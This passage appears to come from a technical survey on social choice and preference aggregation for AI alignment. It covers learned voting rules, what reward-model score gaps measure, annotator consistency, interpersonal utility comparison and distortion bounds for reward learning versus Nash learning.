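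*DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) obtained good results with about 100,000 parameters by summarising the ballots first. One summary records which candidate wins each pairwise contest, another the margin in votes, and a third how often each candidate appears in each position. The table gives the highest accuracy in each study. The comparison is rough because *DeepVoting* used elections of 44 voters and 11 candidates.

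| Rule | Anil and Bao | Matone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 99.9% |
| Borda | 99% | 93.4% |
| Copeland | 83% | 100% |
| Maximin | 80% | 91.3% |
| Kemeny | 94% | not tested |

The network's perfect score for Copeland came on an easy task, since it only had to add up wins that the summary already listed. When Matone and colleagues gave it the number of votes in each contest instead, accuracy fell to 8.7 per cent, about the same as picking one of 11 candidates at random. The vote counts still determine who won each contest, and the network was able to represent the rule, but it failed to learn it.

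Networks can also learn the wrong rule. In a 2022 study by Burka and colleagues, a network trained on plurality winners in elections with seven voters and three candidates matched the plurality result 86 per cent of the time and the Borda result 95 per cent of the time.

Anil and Bao also trained networks to find new rules. They simulated how much each voter would benefit from each candidate, then trained the networks to pick the best candidate for the group from the rankings alone. When the goal was the highest total benefit, the networks matched the best possible rule, which was already known. That rule scores each position in a ranking by the average benefit of the candidates placed there. With three candidates and benefits spread uniformly over all ways of dividing one unit, those averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, equivalent to 3 points for first place, 1 for second and none for last.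 This rule is halfway between plurality and Borda, and red and blue tie under it in the colour example.

When the goal also included equality between voters, the best rule was unknown, and the networks outperformed the classical rules. In both cases, the advantage depends on the simulated benefits resembling real ones. A network trained on voters who each care intensely about one candidate will learn a different rule from one trained on voters who hardly care who wins.

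### Neural networks trained on axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, asked whether networks that reproduce a voting rule's winners also satisfy the rule's principles. They trained three kinds of network on plurality, Borda and Copeland, with up to 77 voters and 7 options, and tested each principle on 400 sampled elections. For neutrality, the principle that a rule treats all options alike, they relabelled the options 50 times in each election and counted the election as a failure if any relabelling changed the winners beyond renaming them.

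One network matched plurality in 95.4 per cent of elections but satisfied neutrality in only 80.5 per cent, whereas plurality always satisfies it. Two of the three designs also often violated anonymity. All three satisfied unanimity in every election tested.

The neutrality test is much stricter than the accuracy test because the network must be right 50 times in a row. If its errors were independent, a network with 95.4 per cent accuracy would pass in only about 9 per cent of elections, so its errors must be concentrated in certain elections, probably close ones. Even so, a rule that sometimes changes the winner when someone reorders the candidates' names is unacceptable in a real election.

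Adding relabelled copies of elections to the training data did not reliably improve neutrality compared with adding the same number of new elections. The copies did reduce the need for new data, since accuracy hardly fell for two of the designs when only a tenth of the examples were freshly sampled.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou had more success when they dropped the examples and trained directly on the conditions. They turned each condition into a loss that is zero when the network satisfies it. The best network converts every ballot into a list of numbers and averages the lists, which guarantees anonymity. It also averages its outputs over all 120 ways of relabelling five options, which guarantees neutrality. They then trained it to name a winner, elect Condorcet winners and respect unanimity. The table shows how often it and some known rules met two of the conditions on uniformly random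 ballots. Every rule listed scored 100 per cent on anonymity, neutrality and unanimity, which are included in the average.

| Rule | Elects Condorcet winner | Independence | Average of five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 80.2% | 28.5% | 81.8% |
| Borda | 95.5% | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| Copeland | 100% | 28.0% | 85.6% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| Trained network | 96.8% | 41.2% | 87.6% |

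Stable Voting is a recent rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. The network comes close to Stable Voting and beats Borda on both measures. It is also a new rule, since even the most similar known rule chose different winners from the network in about 9 per cent of elections.

It is doubtful that the network is a better rule. With 400 elections, the independence figures have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the network's gap to Stable Voting could easily be due to chance. Over five rounds of testing, the network came out slightly ahead on average on uniformly random ballots, but not on two kinds of election in which voters' ballots resemble one another. The average also lets a gain in independence offset a failure to elect a Condorcet winner, which many voting theorists would reject. Stable Voting also has the advantage that people can write it down and check it.

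### Tests on samples and proof over all profiles

Voting theorists traditionally require a proof that a rule satisfies a condition for every profile. With 55 voters and five options, there are about 10¹¹⁴ possible profiles, which is too many to test. An and Du list the certification of learned rules as an open problem.

The case for relying on samples is that requiring a proof can be too strict. Arrow's theorem guarantees that every rule fails in some cases, so the practical question may be how often a rule fails on the elections it will face. A rule with a proven but extremely rare defect may well be preferable to one with a frequent defect. An and Du describe work suggesting that well-known rules can frequently violate desirable conditions on realistic ballots, and that training can reduce these violations.

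Testing a network on a sample of elections only supports conclusions about similar elections. A network that passes 400 random tests could still fail up to 0.7 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests can also be narrower than they appear. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested unanimity only on elections in which all voters agreed about some pair of options. With 11 voters, five options and uniformly random ballots, only about 1 per cent of elections have such a pair, so their perfect unanimity scores on random ballots come almost entirely from very small elections.

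Networks can also do worse on ballots unlike those they were trained on. Matone and colleagues trained networks on uniformly random ballots and tested them on other kinds. The error of their Borda network rose from 0.028 to 0.109 on real elections and 0.135 on single-peaked ballots. For comparison, their network for instant-runoff voting had an error of 0.163 and was right only about one time in ten. Voters who want to manipulate a rule will look for the rare profiles that a sample misses, and neural networks can learn to help them.

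The hardest test for sampling is a condition that the rule provably can't satisfy. The no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a better result by not voting. Matone and colleagues retrained their networks with a penalty for this. On 1,056 new elections, the average violation for the Copeland network fell from 0.222 to 0.0000, and the network still matched Copeland almost perfectly. Yet with at least four candidates and 12 voters, no rule that always picks a single winner can both avoid the paradox and always elect a Condorcet winner. A rule that elects the network's most probable candidate must therefore violate at least one of these conditions in some elections, even if the sample contains no violations.

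Retraining is still useful despite the theorem, because it makes an already rare paradox rarer. The paradox arises in about 4 per cent of profiles, by the estimate that Matone and colleagues cite. They suggest learned rules for settings such as recommender systems, but agree that directly implementing a known rule is often better.

Developers can guarantee some conditions by design instead of testing for them. Averaging the ballots guarantees anonymity for every profile, and averaging over all relabellings of the options guarantees neutrality. A few lines of code could also secure Condorcet consistency and Pareto efficiency. The code would return the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise discard any option that every voter ranks below the same alternative before running the network. Duncan Black's rule already has this structure, but uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet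 winner. The network is then needed only for elections without a Condorcet winner, and testing on samples is needed only for conditions that nobody has been able to build in.

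## What a learned score says about strength of preference

When a reward model pools several people's judgments, the gap between two scores partly reflects how those people split between the two options. Even when the judgments come from one person, it is unclear whether the gap measures strength of preference, because "strength" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | How one could measure it |
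|---|---|
| Reliability: how consistently the person chooses one option | Ask the same question many times |
| Benefit: how much better off the option would make them | Compare their health, comfort or satisfaction afterwards |
| Sacrifice: how much they would give up for it | Offer it in exchange for money or time |
| Importance: how much they think the matter counts | Ask them to rate it |

A person choosing between £10 and £11 takes the £11 almost every time but gains very little by it. Someone who is short of money this month will pay less for a painkiller than they did last month, although it relieves the same pain. People can also care a great deal about which of two strangers gets a kidney without gaining anything themselves.

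### Reliable choices and serious mistakes

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows which of these the model measures. If P is the probability that the person chooses a over b, then

s(a) − s(b) = log(P / (1 − P)).

The gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that one is chosen over the other, so it measures how reliably that answer is chosen. The deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the formula. Only differences between scores for answers to the same question are meaningful, so a medical answer that scores 8 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 3.

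*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer contains dangerously wrong medical advice. People almost always reject the worse answer in both pairs. If they do so 99 per cent of the time, the score gap in each pair is log 99, or about 4.6 points, even though the medical advice could kill someone and the spelling mistake is trivial.

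The gap between two answers' scores would measure benefit if people's judgments were equally noisy in every comparison, but they are less noisy when the difference is easy to see. People reliably choose the answer without a spelling mistake, even though little depends on it. A more important difference can therefore produce a smaller gap. If an annotator without medical training spots the dangerous answer only 70 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.85 points, less than a fifth of the gap for the spelling mistake.

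Developers usually collect only one judgment per pair, so they don't observe these percentages. The score gap for any one pair therefore depends largely on how the reward model generalises from similar pairs.

### Trade-offs between questions

The size of the gaps matters because a developer trains one model to answer every question, and improving some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples while training a language model with direct preference optimization. The total loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

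Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm restricted to ordinal comparisons of answers can always select the best available model, by the following argument. Suppose model A corrects a medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer, while model B corrects spelling in two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall. A second developer could agree about all three comparisons but value the spelling enough to prefer B overall. The two developers would supply identical data, so any algorithm must pick the same model for both, and that model will be the worse one for one of them.

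The theorem applies to comparisons between two answers to the same question. A developer could instead ask whether someone would rather correct the medical error or both spelling mistakes. That question is also ordinal, and the answer would resolve the example. The theorem is therefore a good reason to ask about trade-offs, but it doesn't show that people must supply numbers.

### What people say they would pay

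Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments in which a labeler picked the better of two answers and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In one pair with a high payment, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low payment, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately. Labelers reported that stating a payment took them 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison.

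If w is the stated payment, the reward model minimises

(s(better) − s(worse) − w)²,

summed over the data. On held-out pairs, training on payments gave a mean squared error 56 per cent lower than training on plain choices. That shows the payments contain a pattern a model can learn. It doesn't show that they measure benefit, since the test only asks how well each model predicts further payments.

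A better test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the method using payments favoured the labeler's preferred model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the method using plain choices. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the result probably overstates the benefit of using payments.

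They also trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each kind of data. The first five rows show how often the trained model favoured the answer labelers preferred.

| Measure | Plain choices | Stated payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
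| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on payments, a measure of sacrifice, is no more accurate overall than the comparison model. It does somewhat better on pairs that another model rates as more important, but worse on style. Both the payment-trained model and the comparison model lose nearly all their contests with GPT-4.

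The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly, but people have little experience of buying a better answer to somebody else's question. The data come from five labelers, with one label per pair, and in a separate check the labelers agreed only about 67 per cent of the time. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. It divides each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, which is already a decision about how to compare people.

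### Response times

Other researchers try to infer strength from how quickly people choose. They usually rely on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate m, the difference in scores. With thresholds at +1 and −1 and noise of standard size,

- the probability of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2m)), and
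- the average time to choose is tanh(m)/m.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that this model is exactly the Bradley–Terry model if one ignores response times. The times help most when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found both in theory and in experiments. For example, if m rises from 2 to 4, the probability of choosing the better option goes from 98.2 to 99.97 per cent, which would take many repeated choices to detect, but the average response time falls by almost half.

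*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision-making and notes that experiments often record response times anyway.

Real response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how long the answers are. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator. Their method sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. For two choices, with a gap of g for the faster and h for the slower, it maximises

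[exp(g) / (exp(g) + exp(h) + 1)] × [exp(h) / (exp(h) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, so the formula rewards the model for getting both choices right and for ranking them correctly by strength. When the group has one choice, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with only 61 to 83 per cent of the data. On real comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers, response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which lengthened the times. Using stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3 points, but agreement measures how many people share a preference, so it is weak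 evidence of how strongly any one of them holds it.

Even clean response times would not show which of the two mistakes is more serious. In the drift-diffusion model, times and choices both reflect the same score difference, so recording times only makes the estimate of that difference more precise. People notice a spelling mistake in a second but may need minutes to check medical advice. A method that treats a faster choice as a stronger preference would probably rate the spelling mistake as more serious.

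### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these methods assume that the person has a definite preference to measure. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs recurred in different layouts. In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs and at most 1 per cent of the time on three clear ones.

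Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation. The software asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer over their unusual answers and were less consistent when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. The drift-diffusion model predicts this for close decisions.

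Answers to one controversial pair split 53 to 47. The average participant gave their own most common answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with around 60 per cent if they had tossed a coin. The near-even split therefore came mostly from participants disagreeing with one another and only partly from individuals changing their answers, two causes that pooled scores do not distinguish.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that they reversed their choices 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Predictive models fitted to individual participants had error rates about 16 points higher for those whose choices were least stable than for those whose choices were most stable. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them,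 in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues stress that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone.

### Indifference and inner conflict

A person who splits their answers evenly may not care, or may care a great deal about both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate these cases by using f for the combined weight of a person's reasons for one option and g for the combined weight of their reasons for the other.

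- If f + g is below some threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If f + g is above it but the difference between f and g is small relative to the sum, the person is conflicted.
- Otherwise, the person has a preference.

Flanigan and Si take their examples from the trolley problem, in which somebody must decide what a runaway trolley hits. Choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag might give f = g = 0.01, while choosing between one's mother and a thousand strangers might give f = g = 0.45. A Bradley–Terry model uses only f − g, so it predicts even odds in both cases.

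Forcing undecided people to choose can distort what the model learns. Flanigan and Si simulated people who choose between candidates with five features and, when undecided, pick the one most like themselves. The learned rule lost 2.6 per cent of the available benefit on average, but in its worst decision it lost 39 per cent of the most that any decision could put at stake. When undecided people tossed a coin instead, the losses were 0.5 and 21 per cent.

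Letting people answer "undecided" avoids this and also speeds up learning, because the answer shows that the two options score nearly the same, while a plain choice shows only which one scores higher. The table shows the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions, for a moderate level of indecision. The largest possible error is 2.

| Treatment of indecision | Error |
|---|---|
| People always choose, with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise | 0.16 |
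| People may say "undecided", and the developer discards those answers | 0.34 |
| People may say "undecided", and the model learns from it | 0.014 |

Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted made almost no further difference to the speed of learning. But these people were simulated and reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might say "undecided" to save effort. The algorithm also chose the most informative question each time, which may favour the richer answers. There is some evidence that real people are undecided. One participant in a set of 20 interviews about kidney allocation said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", and Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or changing course, in 18 of the transcripts.

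### Preferences about a whole rule

Some preferences concern a pattern of decisions, so no single comparison can express them. Suppose a rule must allocate two identical goods between Carla and Dev, and a person mainly wants each of them to get one. Asked who should get the first good, the person can only say that it should go to whoever doesn't get the second. Flanigan and Si assume that the person gives equal weight to the possibilities that Carla or Dev gets the second good, so the equality-based reasons for giving the first to either of them cancel out.

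Now suppose the person gives equality 90 per cent of the weight and family 10 per cent, and Carla is a relative. Since equality cancels, the answers reflect only family, and the learned rule gives Carla both goods. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels completely like this, no number of such comparisons can reveal its weight.

A priority that only partly cancels out can be just as misleading. If the person wants Carla to get 55 per cent of the goods and Dev 45 per cent, giving everything to Dev is slightly worse than giving everything to Carla. The balance of considerations then favours Carla for each good, so the learned rule again gives her both, although the person would much rather each of them got one.

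Stated payments don't solve this problem. Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method finds the best model given enough data, but they assume that a model's overall value is the sum of the values of its answers to separate questions. A preference for equality violates that assumption. A developer could instead show people several decisions together, or ask about their priorities directly, as Flanigan and Si propose. People also may not reason as the model assumes. Someone who remembers giving the last good to Carla might well give the next one to Dev, and the data would then contain some evidence of the missing priority.

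### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make a more basic criticism. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, they distinguish four kinds of answer:

- a non-attitude, given by someone who has no opinion but has to respond;
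- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind;
- a measurement artifact, such as an answer from someone who misread the task;
- a genuine preference, which should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

In PRISM, a public data set of chatbot ratings, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another data set, PluriHarms, an annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

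Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57 per cent of them as non-attitudes. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the result doesn't mean that most ratings are meaningless. Ratings out of 100 are also a harsher test than comparisons, because a person can be unsure what number a greeting deserves and still reliably prefer a polite greeting to a rude one.

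Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness rather than random. But ratings can't exceed 100, so if careful annotators put most prompts near the top of the scale, random errors would also lower the average.

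Ghafouri and colleagues reject the usual defence of current practice, which is that a better noise model could account for all this, for example by giving each annotator their own error rate. They argue that a single noise model would treat an answer with no preference behind it like one that depends on the wording, when a developer should discard the former and reword the question for the latter. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators in this way produces better reward models. They also suggest that repeating even a small subset of questions would provide useful evidence of whether the problem is present.

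## Comparing strength of preference between people

Even a developer who knew exactly how strongly each person preferred one answer to another could not simply add the strengths up, because a person's utility scale has no natural zero or unit. If the numbers 0, 5 and 10 describe someone's preferences among three options, so do 32, 41 and 50, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Two thermometers can be calibrated in the same freezing water, but there is no obvious way to calibrate two people's preferences against each other.

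Economists used to add people's utilities together, following Jeremy Bentham. Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them in the 1930s that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. Arrow accepted this view, and votes offered no way around it, since ballots contain no direct comparison of one voter's gain with another's.

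In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) thinks that economists exaggerated the difficulty of comparing strength of preference between people. Someone with a spare concert ticket can usually judge which friend would enjoy the concert most, and that judgment is meaningful even if it is mistaken.

### What each kind of comparison permits

Sen gave each person a number for every option and asked which statements about those numbers are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main cases.

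| What one can compare between people | Example | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | None that meets all of Arrow's conditions |
| Levels | Ines is worse off under x than Jon is | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off |
| Units | Ines gains twice as much as Jon loses | Choose the highest total |
| Position relative to a common zero | Ines is below the poverty line and Jon is above it | Choose the option with the fewest people below zero |
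| All three | All of the above | Choose the highest total after giving extra weight to the badly off |

If any one of levels, units or zeros can be compared between people, Arrow's conditions can be satisfied, once they are restated for numbers instead of rankings. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider such richer information the most promising way around Arrow's impossibility theorem.

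A chatbot can be said to maximise average benefit only if units of benefit are comparable between people. To say that it protects the worst-off, we must be able to compare people's levels of benefit from a common baseline, as MaxMin-RLHF requires.

The comparisons needn't be exact. Sen's example is that we can judge, without a precise scale for everyone, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. In the colour example, red's two supporters scored red 10 and blue 0, while blue's three supporters scored blue 10 and red 9. Choosing red over blue gives red's supporters 20 more units in total and blue's supporters 3 fewer. Red therefore has the higher total unless a unit for blue's supporters is worth more than about 6.7 units for red's supporters. Knowing that the units differ by less than a factor of six is enough to choose red.

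### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities without first assuming that they are comparable between people. It concerns gambles and uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers whose expected value reproduces a person's ranking of gambles. Suppose a supporter of blue is indifferent between red for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of blue and a 10 per cent chance of green. If blue has utility 10 and green has utility 0, red must have utility 9.

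Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking does too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if anyone also finds it strictly better, so does the group.

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the sum of people's utilities, for some choice of each person's unit. But the theorem doesn't identify those units, so it supports a weighted sum without determining the weights. For example, a group that counts the scores of blue's supporters ten times satisfies the premises just as well as one that counts them once. Greaves accepts this objection.

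Sen and John Weymark raise the better-known objection that numbers derived from gambles may not measure well-being, even for one person. Someone who dislikes risk might choose red for certain over a gamble on blue, although they would enjoy blue far more. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen concluded that the theorem is "primarily a representation theorem". He valued it as mathematics but didn't think it supported utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words.

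Her reply may settle the argument about one person's scale, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. This matters for learned models because researchers cite Harsanyi when they take average utility as the goal of training. His theorem gives them a reason to add people's utilities, but it doesn't define a common unit for them.

### The common unit in a pooled model

Suppose person i chooses a over b with probability

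σ(βᵢ · (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))),

where σ is the logistic function, uᵢ is the person's utility and βᵢ measures how closely their choices follow it. A low βᵢ means noisy choices. The choices reveal only the product of βᵢ and uᵢ, because doubling someone's utilities and halving their βᵢ leaves every probability the same.

A pooled Bradley–Terry model has no separate βᵢ for each person, so anyone who reads its scores as average benefits assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. In effect, one unit of utility is the gain that makes a person choose an option 73 per cent of the time. Suppose Erin and Femi would benefit equally from their favourite answers, but Erin reads carefully and picks her favourite 88 per cent of the time, while Femi is tired and does so only 73 per cent of the time. On the model's scale, Erin gains 2 units and Femi gains 1.

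The assumption is easy to miss because individual utilities don't appear in a pooled model. Some theoretical work states it explicitly. For example, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume one value of β for everybody.

Even if the assumption holds, the fitted scores needn't follow average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which most people slightly prefer an option and a minority strongly oppose it. If 70 per cent gain 1 unit and 30 per cent lose 10, the average is a loss of 2.3 units. Yet people choose the option about 51 per cent of the time, so the model gives it the higher score. Making the minority's loss a thousand times larger would barely change the score, since they already reject the option nearly every time.

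Aouad and colleagues also derive a general formula for linear models whose feature differences follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are proportional to an average of people's own weights, with each person counted according to how variable their choices are. As someone's preferences grow stronger, the factor multiplying their weights shrinks at about the same rate, so the model caps their influence, much as a ballot does. This is a milder effect than the researchers describe when they conclude that the model ignores the most confident people in the limit.

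### Other ways to set the unit

A developer who doesn't want to rely on choice noise can set the unit differently. One convention places each person's best and worst options one unit apart. Another gives each person's scores the same variance, and a third uses money. These conventions can lead to different conclusions about which of two people has the stronger preference.

Suppose 11 people score option x at 1 and both y and z at 0, while 10 people score y at 1, z at ½ and x at 0. Each of x's supporters would pay £10 to get x instead of y, and each of y's supporters would pay £20 to get y instead of x. The supporters of x choose it over y 95 per cent of the time, and the supporters of y choose it over x 88 per cent of the time.

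| Unit | Total gain for x's supporters | Total gain for y's supporters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 11 | 10 | x |
| Equal variance | 23.3 | 24.5 | y |
| Money | £110 | £200 | y |
| Log-odds of choice | 32.4 | 19.9 | x |

Equal range resembles one person, one vote, but it gives somebody who hardly cares about the outcome the same weight as somebody whose life depends on it. It also makes the result depend on which other options are available. If y's supporters learn of a fourth option that is as far below x as x is below y, their gap between x and y shrinks to ½, and x leads by 11 to 5. Equal variance has both problems.

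One defence of equal range is that people are as well off as they can be when they get what they most want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view has trouble with expensive tastes and with desires that people have adapted to their circumstances. Sen stresses the second problem. Someone who has long been poor may learn to want little, and satisfying those reduced desires doesn't end the poverty.

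Payments share a common unit, but they reflect wealth as well as benefit. A rich person may offer £20 for a slightly better answer more readily than a poor person offers £2 for an answer they badly need, so adding payments gives the rich more influence. Whitfill and Slocum avoid much of this problem by rescaling each labeler's payments, but the comparison then depends on giving every labeler equal variance rather than on money.

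### When the data fit opposite conclusions

Even if choice noise is the same for everyone, so that utilities in the logistic formula share a common unit, one comparison per person can fail to show which of two options has the higher average utility.

Take three populations choosing between a and b.

| Population | Share choosing a | Average gain from a |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
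| A third favour a by 3, the rest oppose it by about 0.98 | 50% | 0.35 |
| A third oppose a by 3, the rest favour it by about 0.98 | 50% | −0.35 |

In the second population, the strong supporters choose option *a* 95 per cent of the time and the rest choose it 27 per cent of the time, which averages to 50 per cent across the population. Millions of single comparisons would look the same in all three cases, so no method of analysis could tell the cases apart.

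This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Raising someone's gain from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to their chance of choosing the option, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 7. Halpern and colleagues show that average utility is unidentifiable in this way unless choice probabilities are linear in the difference in utility, in which case the share of choices would reveal the average directly.

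### Distortion

A method that can't always find the best option may still find a fairly good one, and distortion measures how far short it can fall. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility achievable with full information to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of it.

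Classical ballots do badly on this measure. Suppose half the voters rank four options a, y, c, b and half rank them b, y, c, a. The Borda rule picks y. If everyone gets 1 unit from their favourite and nothing from the others, y is worth nothing to anybody, so the distortion is infinite. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that even randomized rules have a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. They also prove that Borda gives the highest expected total utility if every utility is a uniform random draw from the same interval, so the worst case may be far from the typical one.

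Noisy choices improve the worst case because they carry some information about strength. In Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and they choose x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter β is the same for everyone and fixes how decisive a person is when one option is better by the full range. With unlimited data but one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

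D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. Nash learning, which aims at a maximal lottery, achieves exactly this. For reward learning without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the distortion is always somewhat above D but never more than D².

| β | Chance of choosing the better option at the largest gap | Nash learning | Reward learning, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
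| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, reward learning's worst case is at least about β, which is twice Nash learning's worst case. The guarantees weaken as people become more decisive, because people who always choose the better option reveal nothing about how much better it is.

The lower limit comes from a case where the comparisons hide a minority's strong preference. With β = 5, suppose 4.8 per cent of people get 1 unit of utility from option a and nothing from any other option, while everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.02 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data can't be used to distinguish a from the other options, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times theirs (0.048 against 0.019).

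The training penalty that keeps a model close to the original can make reward learning much worse. Suppose 2.5 per cent of people get 1 unit of utility from answer b and nothing from a or c, while everybody else gets 1 from c, 0.2 from a and nothing from b. With β = 5, b beats c 3.1 per cent of the time and a beats c 3.0 per cent of the time. If c appears in comparisons 500 times as often as a or b, the reward model scores b above a, even though people choose a over b 71 per cent of the time. This is harmless if the trained model can output c. But if the original model almost never produces c and the penalty keeps it that way, training favours b, whose average utility is 0.025, over a, whose average is 0.195.

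Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β, whereas Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any such constraint. Their example requires the comparisons to come from a source very different from the original model's answers. They leave open how large the losses from reward learning can be when the two match, which is closer to common practice.

These guarantees also depend on how the utilities are normalised. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1, with a shared β, rules out anyone whose preferences are far stronger than everybody else's. Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on the zero point. If two options have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio is 2, but adding 0.8 to everyone's utilities reduces it to 1.11 without changing any choices. Measuring distortion therefore requires a fixed zero point as well as the common unit needed to rank options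 by total utility.

### Guarantees for groups

A method that does well on average across the population can still serve some groups badly. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published a method that gives every group the same guarantee D, measured against the best single lottery over answers for that group. The groups can overlap, so a person might belong to one by age and another by job. The developer must define the groups in advance and know who belongs to each.

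The method keeps a lottery for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of that user's groups, collects one comparison from the user and updates those lotteries. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

The guarantee improves when members of a group agree. If β is 5 and the group's best lottery gives members 0.05 less utility on average than their individual favourites would, then with enough data the method gives them at most 0.08 less than that lottery. If nearly all members share a favourite that the model is allowed to output, distortion approaches 1.

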